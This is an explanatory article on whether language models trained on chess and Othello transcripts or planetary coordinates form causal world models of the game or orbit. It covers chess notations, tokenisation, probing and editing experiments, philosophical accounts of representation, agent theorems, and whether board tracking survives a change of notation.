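# Testing whether language models build internal models of games and physical systems, and whether those models survive a change of notation

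## Games and physical systems written as sequences of tokens

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Most language models learn from human writing, but the same procedure works on any sequence of symbols, and researchers have applied it to the moves of chess and Othello games and to the coordinates of orbiting planets. A short computer program can work out the exact situation behind each of these sequences (where the pieces stand, or where the planet is and how fast it is moving), which is rarely possible with prose. Researchers can therefore check whether a network that predicts the sequence well has also learned to represent the situation, or whether it relies only on regularities in the symbols. One way to check is to write the same game or orbit in different symbols and see whether the network still performs well.

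### States, actions and transition rules

The *state* of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what can happen next. An *action* is a choice that changes the state, such as a move in a game. The *transition rule* T gives the next state s′ = T(s, a) from the current state s and the action a. If the rule allows only one s′ for each s and a, the system is *deterministic*. Chess and Othello are deterministic because neither involves dice or hidden cards. A planet's orbit is also deterministic, but it involves no actions, so its rule is s′ = T(s).

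The position of the pieces on a chessboard doesn't fully determine which moves are legal, because some rules depend on earlier moves. A player may castle, moving king and rook together, only if neither piece has moved before. If a pawn has just advanced two squares, an enemy pawn beside it may capture it *en passant*, as if it had advanced only one, but only on the next move. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) therefore defines the state as the contents of the 64 squares, the side to move, the castling rights, any en passant possibility and two counters. One counter numbers the moves, and the other is used for the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

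Their definition leaves out the list of earlier positions, which matters only for the rule that a game can end in a draw when the same position has come up three times. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, Junkin and Nathanson (2025) single out this rule as the exception in chess to the Markov property (the future depends on the past only through the present state).

Othello has simpler rules. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, Black moves first, and every move must outflank at least one enemy disc. A player outflanks enemy discs by trapping a straight row of them between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs flip to the player's colour. A player who cannot outflank any discs forfeits the turn. The state is the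 contents of each square and the side to move.

A list of Othello moves shows which squares hold discs, but to learn their colours one has to replay the game, because a disc may flip many times. For example, in the labelling used in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), Black can open at C5. This traps the white disc at D5 against the black one at E5 and flips it, so the single symbol "C5" changes two squares. The transcripts have no symbol for a forfeited turn, so which player made a given move can also depend on the board.

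For planets the transition rule is Newton's. With the sun at the origin and the planet at position **r**, the planet accelerates according to

d²**r**/dt² = −GM **r** / |**r**|³,

where M is the sun's mass and G the gravitational constant. Position alone does not fix what happens next, because a planet at a given point might be moving in any direction at any speed. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, accordingly take the state to be the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Two successive positions can stand in for position and velocity. For a short time step Δt,

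**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) − GM **r**(t) / |**r**(t)|³ · Δt²,

which is why Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, describe the next position as depending on the present and previous ones and on none before.

A game transcript lists actions and leaves out most of the board, while a list of coordinates shows part of a physical system's state directly but leaves out the velocities and masses.

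### Predicting the next token

To train a language model, a researcher first cuts each sequence into units called *tokens*, all drawn from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Given the tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its *weights*, so as to lower the average of

−log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

over the training data. This quantity falls as the network puts more probability on the token that actually followed. No board and no planet enters the calculation.

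Most networks in this field are transformers. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of articles on how these networks work inside, describes a transformer as a token embedding followed by a stack of blocks and then an unembedding. The embedding is a table with one vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary. The network receives this vector instead of the symbol and has no access to the symbol's spelling.

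Each position in the sequence then has its own running vector, the *residual stream*, which passes through the model's layers, also called blocks. In each layer, attention brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it, so each layer's results remain available to later layers. After the last layer, the unembedding turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token, and these scores are then converted into probabilities.

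A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes for a particular input. Its weights stay the same for every input once training is over, so if the network represents the current position of a game, that representation must be in the activations.

The smaller experiments use networks on the scale of Li and colleagues' Othello network, which has eight layers, vectors of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square outside the central four. The 60 embedding vectors start out random, so they don't reflect that C4 lies directly below B4 on the board. Any geometry the network learns has to come from the order of moves in the transcripts.

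In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on up to 200,000 chess games written as sequences of moves. They used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with twelve layers and vectors of 768 numbers, but trained it from scratch, so anything the model learned about chess came from those moves.

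A general language model, of the kind behind a chatbot, is trained on a large amount of text, which may well include chess rules, annotated games and chess notation. Researchers test it by putting a game or a position into the prompt, and a correct answer might draw on any of that training text. Its developers also fixed its vocabulary before the experiment, with ordinary text in mind.

Junkin and Nathanson trained two small chess models from scratch, one on lists of moves and one on descriptions of positions. They also fine-tuned Llama, Meta's pretrained general language model, on prompts that contained a position and its legal moves.

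### One position in four notations

An *encoding* is a way of writing states or actions as a string of symbols. An encoding that people already use is usually called a *notation*. Chess has several notations, and the four relevant to these experiments all name a square by a letter for its column, or file (a to h from White's left), and a digit for its row, or rank (1 to 8 from White's side). In one possible opening, White advances the king's pawn two squares to e4, Black advances its own king's pawn two squares to e5, and White moves the kingside knight to f3.

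In Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN), the notation of most chess books, the three moves are

`e4 e5 Nf3`

Edwards's *PGN-Standard* (1994) sets the rules for writing chess moves. A move is written as a capital letter for the piece, omitted for pawns, followed by the destination square. An "x" marks a capture, "+" a check and "#" a checkmate, while castling is written "O-O" or "O-O-O". The starting square is normally left out. If White's knights are on b1 and g1, for example, a reader of "Nf3" needs to know the position to see that only the knight on g1 can reach f3.

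When two pieces of the same type can legally move to the same square, the writer adds a letter or digit to tell them apart. In the standard's example, white knights on c3 and g1 both attack e2, so the moves are written "Nce2" and "Nge2". If a black bishop on b4 pins the c3 knight to its king, only the g1 knight can legally move to e2, and its move is written "Ne2". The correct spelling of a SAN move can therefore depend on a piece on the other side of the board.

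Portable Game Notation (PGN) wraps SAN into a record of a whole game. It adds headers for players, date and event, numbers the moves and closes with the result, so that the moves of an unfinished game read

`1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 *`

UCI notation takes its name from the Universal Chess Interface, which Rudolf Huber and Stefan Meyer-Kahlen designed to connect chess engines with graphical programs. The description by Meyer-Kahlen, in *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, specifies a "long" form with the starting square followed by the destination:

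`e2e4 e7e5 g1f3`

UCI notation includes no piece letter except at the end of a promotion such as "e7e8q", where a pawn becomes a queen. White's kingside castling is written "e1g1", which records the king's move but not the rook's move from h1 to f1.

SAN, PGN and UCI all record what the players did. Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) records where the game now stands:

`rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2`

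The string has six fields separated by spaces. The longest describes the board rank by rank from the eighth down to the first, using capitals for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. The third rank, "5N2", has five empty squares, a white knight on f3 and two more empty squares. The remaining fields give the side to move (b, for Black), the castling rights (KQkq, meaning both sides may still castle either way), the en passant square (none), the number of moves by either side since the last capture or pawn move (1) and the number of the current full move (2).

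Junkin and Nathanson note that a list of legal moves always determines one FEN string, but many lists can lead to the same string. For example, 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.Nc3 and 1.Nc3 Nf6 2.Nf3 produce the same one. The counters can also differ between positions that look identical on the board. If White plays the knight first and the pawn second in the worked example (1.Nf3 e5 2.e4), every piece ends up on the same square, but the fifth field is 0 instead of 1 because the last move is a pawn move. Under the *PGN-Standard*, the en passant field also becomes "e3", although no black pawn can capture there.

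### Cutting the string into tokens

*Tokenisation* cuts a written string into tokens, each with its own learned vector. The same UCI string can be cut in several ways, so the notation alone does not determine what the network receives.

| Unit | The three moves as tokens | Tokens | Size of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole move | e2e4, e7e5, g1f3 | 3 | 20,480 moves |
| Square | e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3 | 6 | 77 |
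| Character, without spaces | e, 2, e, 4, e, 7, e, 5, g, 1, f, 3 | 12 | 19 characters |

Walker and Lyons treat each whole move as one token. Their figure of 20,480 is 64 starting squares × 64 destinations × 5 promotion options (none, queen, rook, bishop or knight), and it includes many moves that no piece could make. Toshniwal and colleagues split moves into squares and use this same line as their example. Their 77 tokens are the 64 squares, ten piece symbols and three special markers. A character vocabulary needs only the eight file letters, the eight digits and the promotion letters q, r and n, because b for bishop is already a file letter.

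The way moves are split into tokens determines which relationships between them are visible in the input and which the network must learn. With whole-move tokens, "e2e4" and "e2e3" start out as unrelated as any other pair, and the network has to learn that both move a piece away from e2. Square tokens make the shared starting square visible, but e2 and e4 are still two arbitrary symbols. Character tokens show that e2 and e4 share an "e", but they make the sequence four times as long as whole-move tokens do. Experiments are needed to determine how much these differences affect learning.

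A general language model's tokeniser merges frequent runs of characters regardless of what they mean in chess. Junkin and Nathanson found that Llama's tokeniser turned the FEN letters "pk", a black pawn beside a black king, into a single token. They forced it to split the string into characters and replaced the digits for empty squares with full stops, so that "r1bqk2r" became "r.bqk..r" and each square had its own symbol.

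### Turning a coordinate into a token

A planet's coordinate can take any value in a range, so it has no ready-made list of symbols. Vafa and colleagues made one by *binning*: they cut the range of each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the mean distance from the Earth to the sun), into 7,000 equal intervals and gave each interval a token. Liu and colleagues write out the rule. With L = 50 and V = 7,000, a coordinate x falls into bin number

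k = ⌊(x/L + 1) · V/2⌋,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. A planet at x = 1.01 AU lands in bin 3,570, and one at x = 1.02 AU in bin 3,571. Each bin is about 0.014 AU wide, or some two million kilometres. The y coordinate goes through the same steps with a separate set of tokens, and the network predicts a pair of tokens for each new position.

Each bin then gets its own vector of 768 random numbers, so before training, the vectors for bins 3,570 and 3,571 are no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the range. Anyone reading "1.01" and "1.02" already knows that the two numbers are close, but the network has to learn the order and spacing of the bins from data, and it may do so badly.

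### Legal moves with or without a board

After Li and colleagues trained their Othello network on 20 million random legal games, its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time in games it had not seen. The network could be this accurate because it tracks the state of the board, or because it has memorised what they call "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between symbols.

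Castling shows how well a network might predict moves from such correlations alone. In UCI notation, a network could treat "e1g1" as available to White once earlier moves have started from f1 and g1, provided none has started from e1 or h1. It could apply this rule to the move strings without representing the board. In the worked example, the rule correctly excludes castling because the bishop has not yet left f1, and it would be right in many ordinary games. It fails when the bishop has gone out and come back to f1, or when a black bishop on a6 attacks f1 along an open diagonal, since the king may not cross an attacked square. A network that tracked the pieces would get these cases right. The two networks would predict much the same moves in most games, so a researcher cannot tell from a high rate of legal moves which one they have trained.

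## What counts as a causal world model

Researchers often say a network that tracks the board has a *world model*, but they use the term for several things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictors of a system's dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among the systems called world models. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take, a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. In research on the internals of language models, the term often means only a representation of the current state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses this narrower definition and leaves the effects of actions to later work.

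In experiments on games and orbits, a world model is an internal representation from which one can recover the system's state and which follows its transition rule. It is a *causal* world model if the network uses it, so that changing the represented state changes the predictions as the rules require. Showing that a network has one requires evidence for four separate claims, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

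### Prediction, decodability, use and robustness

Let x be a sequence of moves, s(x) the state it leads to, and L(s) the set of legal moves in state s. Splitting the network at some layer gives f₁, which turns x into activations z = f₁(x), and f₂, which turns z into probabilities for the next move.

The network *predicts well* if it puts nearly all its probability on moves in L(s(x)) when given new sequences from the same source as its training data. For human games or orbits, where some continuations are more likely than others, it predicts well if its loss is close to the lowest possible.

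A lookup table can predict perfectly. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a tic-tac-toe program that looks up the sequence of moves so far. The table is small because players can fill the board in at most 9! = 362,880 orders. Still, it seems unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game.

The state is *decodable* if some function g, from a class of simple functions fixed in advance, gives g(f₁(x)) = s(x) on nearly all held-out sequences. Usually g is a *probe*, a small classifier or regression trained on the activations. Without a limit on g's complexity, decodability would not show that the model had computed the state, because a powerful enough g could recover the moves from the activations and replay the game itself.

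The lookup table fails this test. Suppose it has one unit per row, and that unit switches on only when the row's sequence comes up. A linear probe can learn the right board for every row in its training data, but those rows contain no information about the others, so the probe fails on new rows.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add two conditions to rule out trivial successes. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function recovers the state directly from the input, and *emergent* only if none recovers it from the output. The first condition matters in tic-tac-toe, where a linear function of the moves gives the whole board because X plays on odd turns, O plays on even turns, and marks never change. In Othello, discs flip, so no linear function of the moves gives the whole board.

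Physical data can contain the state in the same way, since two successive positions of a planet give its approximate velocity. More generally, Floris Takens proved that 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the state of a smooth n-dimensional system, up to a change of coordinates. A probe that finds velocity in a network's activations is therefore weak evidence of a world model unless it does better than the same kind of probe on the input.

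A network *uses* the decoded state if its output changes to match when a researcher edits that state. If edited activations z′ represent a different state s′ = g(z′), then f₂(z′) should favour the moves in L(s′). A probe may decode a state that the network does not use. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine activations in two parts, one containing the world model and the other supplying everything that the later layers work with. A probe would read the state perfectly from the first part, but editing that part would not change the network's output.

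They call a world model *causally complete* if it determines the network's whole output. They also accept a weaker kind that determines only one aspect of the output. In a network trained on human chess games, for example, the model of the board might determine which moves the network treats as legal, while its choice among those moves also depends on signs of how strong the players are.

Finally, the use of the state is *robust* if the decoding and the response to edits stay correct for sequences from a different source that obey the same transition rule, such as games with unusual positions or games in another notation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that general-purpose networks have at most *local* world models, which hold for only some states of the world. If they are right, the practical question is how far beyond the training data a world model holds.

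### Heuristics and weak players

The castling rule based on earlier move strings is a local heuristic that works without representing the board. A network built entirely from such rules could predict well even if no simple probe could recover the position. But a network can also use heuristics to keep track of a board. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell describes a 2024 analysis in which student researchers found many small rules inside the Othello network. One rule is that B4 is empty if the token for B4 does not appear before A4 in the transcript. Individual rules are sometimes wrong, and some contradict each other, but together they almost always produce the right board.

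That network meets the definition of use, because editing its represented board changed the moves it predicted as legal to match. Its robustness depends on the rules it uses to compute the board. If an unusual game made many of those rules wrong at once, the represented board would be wrong too, and the network would predict illegal moves from it.

Mitchell's own, stricter definition requires a world model to be causal, relevant to the task, abstract or compressed, and easy to use for answering questions. Her example is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, which she contrasts with Ptolemy's epicycles, an ancient scheme of circles upon circles. She accepts that the Othello network's board representation is causal and relevant, but considers the network closer to the epicycles if the 2024 analysis is right. For instance, it could not easily adapt to a 10×10 board.

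A network that tracked every reachable 8×8 position through thousands of local rules would be robust by the definition above but would fail Mitchell's test. Compression is still good evidence of robustness, because a short general rule applies to positions nobody has checked, unlike local rules that each cover only their own cases.

A model that tracks the board perfectly can meet all four definitions and still play badly. The state and the transition rule determine which moves are possible and where they lead, but choosing well also requires some estimate of which resulting positions are better. A network trained on random legal games may track the board perfectly even though nothing in its training favours good moves.

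### A chess engine inside a language model

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected SmolLM3-3B, a small general language model, to a network from the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine network takes a position from its FEN string and represents it as 64 vectors, one for each square. New attention layers, called the "bridge", let the language model use these vectors as it writes a move and an explanation. The researchers also gave the 64 squares and 12 piece types their own tokens, partly because the language model's tokeniser split square names inconsistently.

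The finished system, Queen, reached an Elo rating of 2697 for playing strength, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster on the chess site Lichess. The engine network alone has a rating of 2987, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026).

Novaknown also reports that Queen falls from 2697 to 514 without its engine, but those ratings come from different stages of training. Bhaskar and colleagues ran the experiment on an early version that rated 1782 with the engine. They replaced the engine with a written list of every piece and its square and kept the same training questions about chess positions. The resulting model rated 514. Their method gave the same rating to a different model that lost all 32 of its games, so 514 reflects the bottom of the scale more than the model's strength. On tactical puzzles, the share of first moves that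 avoided a serious mistake fell from 73.9% to 9.7%.

The language model played very badly even though the written list gave it the complete state, with the same information as the FEN string. It no longer had the engine's processed version of the position, which also reflects which moves are promising.

In another experiment, Bhaskar and colleagues kept the engine but skipped the stage where the system learns to answer questions about the board from the engine's vectors. This version also rated 514, and only 1.3% of its first moves on the puzzles avoided a serious mistake. This is close to a real case of a state that is decodable but unused, because the engine's vectors presumably still contained the position, but the language model had not learned to use them.

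After the full question training, the system answered 99.97% of questions about where pieces stood. This knowledge is neither learned nor emergent by the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, because the engine receives the board as input and the training rewards correct reports of it. Questions about the position after one to eight further moves are more informative, because the engine network processes only the starting position and the bridge and language model have to work out what the moves change. They answered 99.97% of these questions about piece locations and 96.07% of those about legal moves, captures, checks and attacks. The language side of Queen can evidently apply the transition rule over short sequences once trained directly to do so.

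Queen chose a different move from the engine in 53.8% of 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, so it does not simply repeat the engine's first choice. But the removal experiment shows that its strength depends heavily on the engine's vectors. To test whether it uses the represented *board*, a researcher would have to edit one square in those vectors and check whether the recommended move changes accordingly. The result would apply to the combined system, so the researcher could not credit it to language-model training alone.

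### Structural correspondence and exploitation

Philosophers have a similar problem in deciding when a brain state represents something outside the brain. On one family of accounts, representation depends on *structural correspondence*. This is a mapping m from internal states to things in the world, where a relation R holds between internal states a and b when a matching relation S holds between m(a) and m(b). For example, cells in a rat's hippocampus that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together.

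Structural correspondences are so common that they prove little by themselves. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's requirement that the system also *exploit* the correspondence. Williams divides exploitation into causal sensitivity and success relevance.

Causal sensitivity means that the system's processing responds to the internal relation. If neurons differed in colour, their shades might happen to match something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's shade. Success relevance means that the match with the world helps explain why the system succeeds at its task. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the brain responded to the distances between its activity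 patterns, their match with the asteroids would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

Causal sensitivity is close to "use" as defined above. Success relevance also requires deciding what the task is. Williams argues that a language model trained only on next-token prediction succeeds when it predicts likely text, whether or not the text is true. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard, "Warsaw" would still be the successful prediction. Later training on human ratings can make truth part of the task, because raters reject answers for being false.

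Williams then asks how to tell whether a model exploits a correspondence with the world or with the statistics of words. Chen and colleagues (2023) moved a model's activations away from the correct coordinates of a city and found that the model became worse at naming the city's country. Williams objects that they scored true answers when they should have scored probable text, and that they did not compare the effect with the effect of disturbing the correspondence with word statistics. He proposes strengthening each correspondence separately to see which improves performance more.

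Games make the comparison easier. In random Othello games, the best prediction spreads all its probability over the legal moves, so an accurate internal representation of the board directly helps the model predict moves. Researchers can also construct positions where the board and the usual move patterns lead to different predictions, such as a chess position in which the bishop has returned to f1 and blocks castling.

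Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, gather five conditions from different philosophical theories. Internal states must carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support recognisable patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five, with training taking the place of natural selection. The Othello network is one of their main examples.

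Some researchers reserve "world model" for a representation of objects, their properties and the causal relations between them that is coherent across contexts and abstract enough to generalise. They doubt that evidence from Othello is enough to show that a language model has one, since the game's rules resemble a grammar that permits some moves and forbids others. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that a system relying on memorisation can still carry information, but may not count as representing anything if representation requires robust models or reasoning.

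### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

So far, "causal" has described what a representation does inside a network. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) use it to describe what a model contains. Their causal model records which variables in the environment influence which others, and how strongly, so it can be used to predict what would happen if a variable were changed from outside. They prove that an agent that adapts well to enough different changes must have learned such a model.

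The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. A *local intervention* replaces the value v of one variable with f(v), regardless of the other variables' values. A *mixture* applies several such interventions with given probabilities. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. Its *regret* δ is the gap between its expected utility and the best attainable expected utility.

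The theorem has three main premises. The decision must not affect the environmental variables that determine the utility. The best policy must depend on the environment's probabilities. Regret must stay within δ under every mixture of local interventions. For almost all such environments, the agent's policies then determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility, with errors that shrink to zero as δ does. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

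The proof uses the points at which an agent changes its mind. Take a choice between two options, and let Δ(σ) be the expected advantage of the first option under intervention σ. If σ₁ occurs with probability q and σ₂ otherwise, the advantage is

qΔ(σ₁) + (1 − q)Δ(σ₂).

Δ(σ) is the expected utility advantage of one option over another under intervention σ. When Δ(σ₁) and Δ(σ₂) have opposite signs, and σ₁ is applied with probability q and σ₂ otherwise, an optimal agent switches options at q = Δ(σ₂)/(Δ(σ₂) − Δ(σ₁)). An observer who finds this switching point can calculate the ratio of the two advantages. If one of the interventions fixes all the relevant variables, its advantage follows from the known utility function, and the ratio then gives the other advantage. Repeating this with many mixtures of interventions recovers the causal model.

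Next-token prediction satisfies the first premise, since guessing the next move does not alter the recorded game, and Richens and Everitt explicitly include prediction tasks. It usually satisfies the second as well. But ordinary training does not guarantee the third, because it lowers the average loss on one source of sequences, which puts no limit on the loss after that source changes. A standard predictor also has no input indicating which change has occurred. The theorem therefore does not apply to a network just because it predicts legal moves in ordinary games. A researcher would first have to show that the network stays accurate under a wide range of changes, which is the robustness in dispute.

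### Agents that pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that pursue many goals in a single environment. They define a world model as an estimate P̂ of the probability P of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities and some route from every state to every other. They also assume that the agent observes the full state, receives a goal as input and chooses its actions without randomness.

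A goal can contain up to n subgoals in sequence and can offer alternatives. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If n is greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. Even an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent must encode fairly accurate probabilities if it can handle goals this long.

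*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) restates a method for extracting a world model from an agent's choices. To estimate P, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, an observer gives the agent a goal involving ten attempts at a in s. The agent must either begin with one action and then reach s′ at most k times, or begin with another and then reach s′ more than k times. If P is 0.3, the chance of at most two successes is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65. An optimal agent therefore changes its first action when k rises from 2 to 3, and the observer estimates P as 3/10.

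Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent only partly observes. He also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

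A plain next-token predictor fits this description poorly, because it receives no goal and does not choose actions to reach one. Several of the systems also violate the theorem's assumptions about the environment. Captured chess pieces do not come back, an Othello board only fills up, and a planet has continuous states and no actions. A street map comes closest, because it has a finite set of junctions with routes between them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), on language models that simulate environments for other programs, cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. A language model that follows instructions is more like a goal-directed agent than a plain predictor is, but applying the theorem to it would require showing that it performs near the optimum across the required goals.

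Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not encode the transition probabilities at all. This does not imply that next-token predictors lack world models. A network that accurately predicts a planet's next position is computing the transition rule, at least for orbits like those in its data, whether it uses Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces. A game network outputs the next move rather than the next board, so its outputs alone don't show whether it encodes the game's transition rule.

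Even where the theorem applies, it establishes only that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition rule. Richens and colleagues state that it does not show that the agent uses a world model, for planning or anything else. They also warn that editing experiments risk circularity, because expecting an agent to respond correctly to a changed internal state comes close to assuming that it already has a causal world model. However, the experimenter can test for the response rather than assume it, because the edit would not change the predicted moves if the later layers did not use the part of the activations that a probe reads.

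## What changes when the same game is written differently

A chess player who reads both SAN and UCI notation will name the same legal moves whichever one records the game. Researchers hold language models to the same standard, and if a model answers correctly in one notation but wrongly in another, they take this as a sign that it relies on the notation rather than the position. This inference holds only if the notations do not differ in other ways that affect the answer, and chess notations differ in several.

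### The argument from encoding invariance

Let e₁ and e₂ be two encodings, h the game so far, and q a question about it, such as which moves are legal. A network is *encoding invariant* on q if its answers from e₁(h) and from e₂(h) are equivalent for every h. The argument then runs:

1. e₁(h) and e₂(h) determine the same state.
2. A network that answers from a model of the state gives equivalent answers to both.
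3. So if the answers differ, the network's answer depends on the notation.

Worse performance in a new notation does not establish that a network lacks a model of the game. The network has to turn the string into a state before it can apply any rules, and the dependence on notation may arise in that first step. A grandmaster who had never seen FEN would fail a question written in it despite knowing chess. Similar performance across notations is inconclusive too, because a network could learn separate heuristics for SAN and UCI strings, and both sets could be accurate in ordinary games.

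Most of the training experiments compare two networks, each trained on a different notation. These experiments show how much the notation affects what a network learns, but they do not test invariance directly, because they cannot show whether a single network gives inconsistent answers when the notation changes.

Even a network with a good model of the state may answer differently in two notations, because the notations may show different parts of the state, require different amounts of computation, differ in how often they appeared in the training text, or break into tokens differently.

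### What SAN, UCI and FEN each show

Replaying a complete game from the start gives the same position in SAN as in UCI, so the first premise holds for complete games. But the two notations make different facts explicit. The SAN move "Bxe5+" shows that a bishop captured a piece on e5 and that the move gave check. The UCI version, "b2e5", shows the bishop's starting square but not the type of piece, the capture or the check.

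*ChessQA* (2025), a set of chess questions for language models, uses UCI because the spelling of a move in SAN depends on the position. SAN's extra marks, such as those for capture, check and checkmate, are redundant for a network that tracks the board perfectly, but they can correct one that tracks it badly. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) trains chess models on PGN with a 32-character vocabulary that has separate symbols for these three marks, so its models receive them throughout each game. For Queen, Bhaskar and colleagues name the captured piece, which neither SAN nor UCI does. They write a capture as the moving piece, its starting square, the captured piece and the destination.

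Junkin and Nathanson point out that FEN gives the position without the history, so a model trained on it cannot predict a draw by repetition. The first premise is therefore false for FEN and PGN when the question involves repetition, though it holds for the legality of moves. The history may also help a model in practice. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini blundered less often when the prompt listed the previous moves as well as the position.

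Toshniwal and colleagues measured how much explicit information about the state helps. They chose UCI because its starting squares let them question a model without any extra machinery. After the moves

`e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6`

they gave the model the token "f1" and took its next token as the square to which it would move the piece there. White has a bishop on f1, which can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. An answer of "g1" would suggest that the model had lost track of what kind of piece it was, and "g2" that it had forgotten White's own pawn. In SAN the matching prompt would be "B", which could mean the bishop on f1 or the one on c1.

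They then added piece labels to the notation. In one version, each move in the training games had a fixed chance (25% for the two smaller training sets, 15% for the largest) of starting with a token for the piece type, and the test games had no labels. In another, every move had a label in both training and testing. They tested the models on 1,000 positions from 51 to 100 moves into a game, counting each player's moves separately. The table gives the percentage of legal answers, first for the piece that moved next in the real game and then for another piece that could have moved.

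| Training games | No labels | Labels on some training moves | Labels on every move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0 / 65.5 | 88.4 / 80.4 | 87.0 / 78.8 |
| 50,000 | 92.9 / 85.8 | 94.9 / 87.9 | 94.7 / 88.3 |
| 200,000 | 97.7 / 91.9 | 97.0 / 93.1 | 98.2 / 95.2 |

The first two versions were tested on the same games, so the labels must have helped the network learn to track pieces. With 15,000 training games, the labels added more than 14 percentage points. With 200,000, the benefit disappeared for the piece that moved next and shrank to about one point for other pieces. With enough data, the network evidently learns to infer the information in the labels.

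The occasional labels also let the researchers test directly whether a model tracked where the pieces were. Given a game followed by "N", a model trained on 200,000 games predicted the square of a movable knight at least 99.6% of the time, and it did as well with the other pieces. It was less reliable at listing every legal move. For a piece with five legal destinations, for example, the researchers checked how many of the model's five most probable squares were legal. The unlabelled model scored 85.6% on this measure. Its training games came from people, who rarely play most of the moves available to them.

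### Recovering the board from the moves

The second premise is that a network can compute the state from either string. For a list of moves, this may take a lot of computation. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved that tracking a chess game in UCI notation is as hard as composing permutations.

Suppose that five objects stand in a row and someone follows a list of instructions, such as "swap 1 and 3, swap 3 and 5". To find where the first object ends up, one has to combine all the swaps in order. The proof turns any such list into a chess game. Black has a rook on a8 and queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. These twelve moves swap the pieces on a8 and c8:

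`a8a7 a1b1 c8c6 b1a1 a7c7 a1b1 c6a6 b1a1 c7c8 a1b1 a6a8 b1a1`

Black moves the piece on a8 to c8 via a7 and c7, and the piece on c8 to a8 via c6 and a6. White only moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Similar sequences swap the other pairs. The string is the same wherever the rook is, so a network that could always determine whether the rook had returned to a8 could also compose any list of permutations of five objects.

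This problem is NC¹-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that transformers, which have a fixed number of layers, can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class for circuits whose depth stays constant however long the input is. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it. If it is, no transformer can correctly track the board through UCI games of every length in a single pass through its layers. A model that writes out intermediate positions before answering gets another pass for each token.

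SAN removes the difficulty from this construction. Each of Black's moves would begin with "R" or "Q", so a network could find the rook's square from the destination of Black's last "R" move, without combining the swaps. Merrill and colleagues say only that SAN may make tracking easier, and their proof does not cover it. Still, the example shows how a network could encode the rules perfectly and fail in UCI but not in SAN because it had too few layers.

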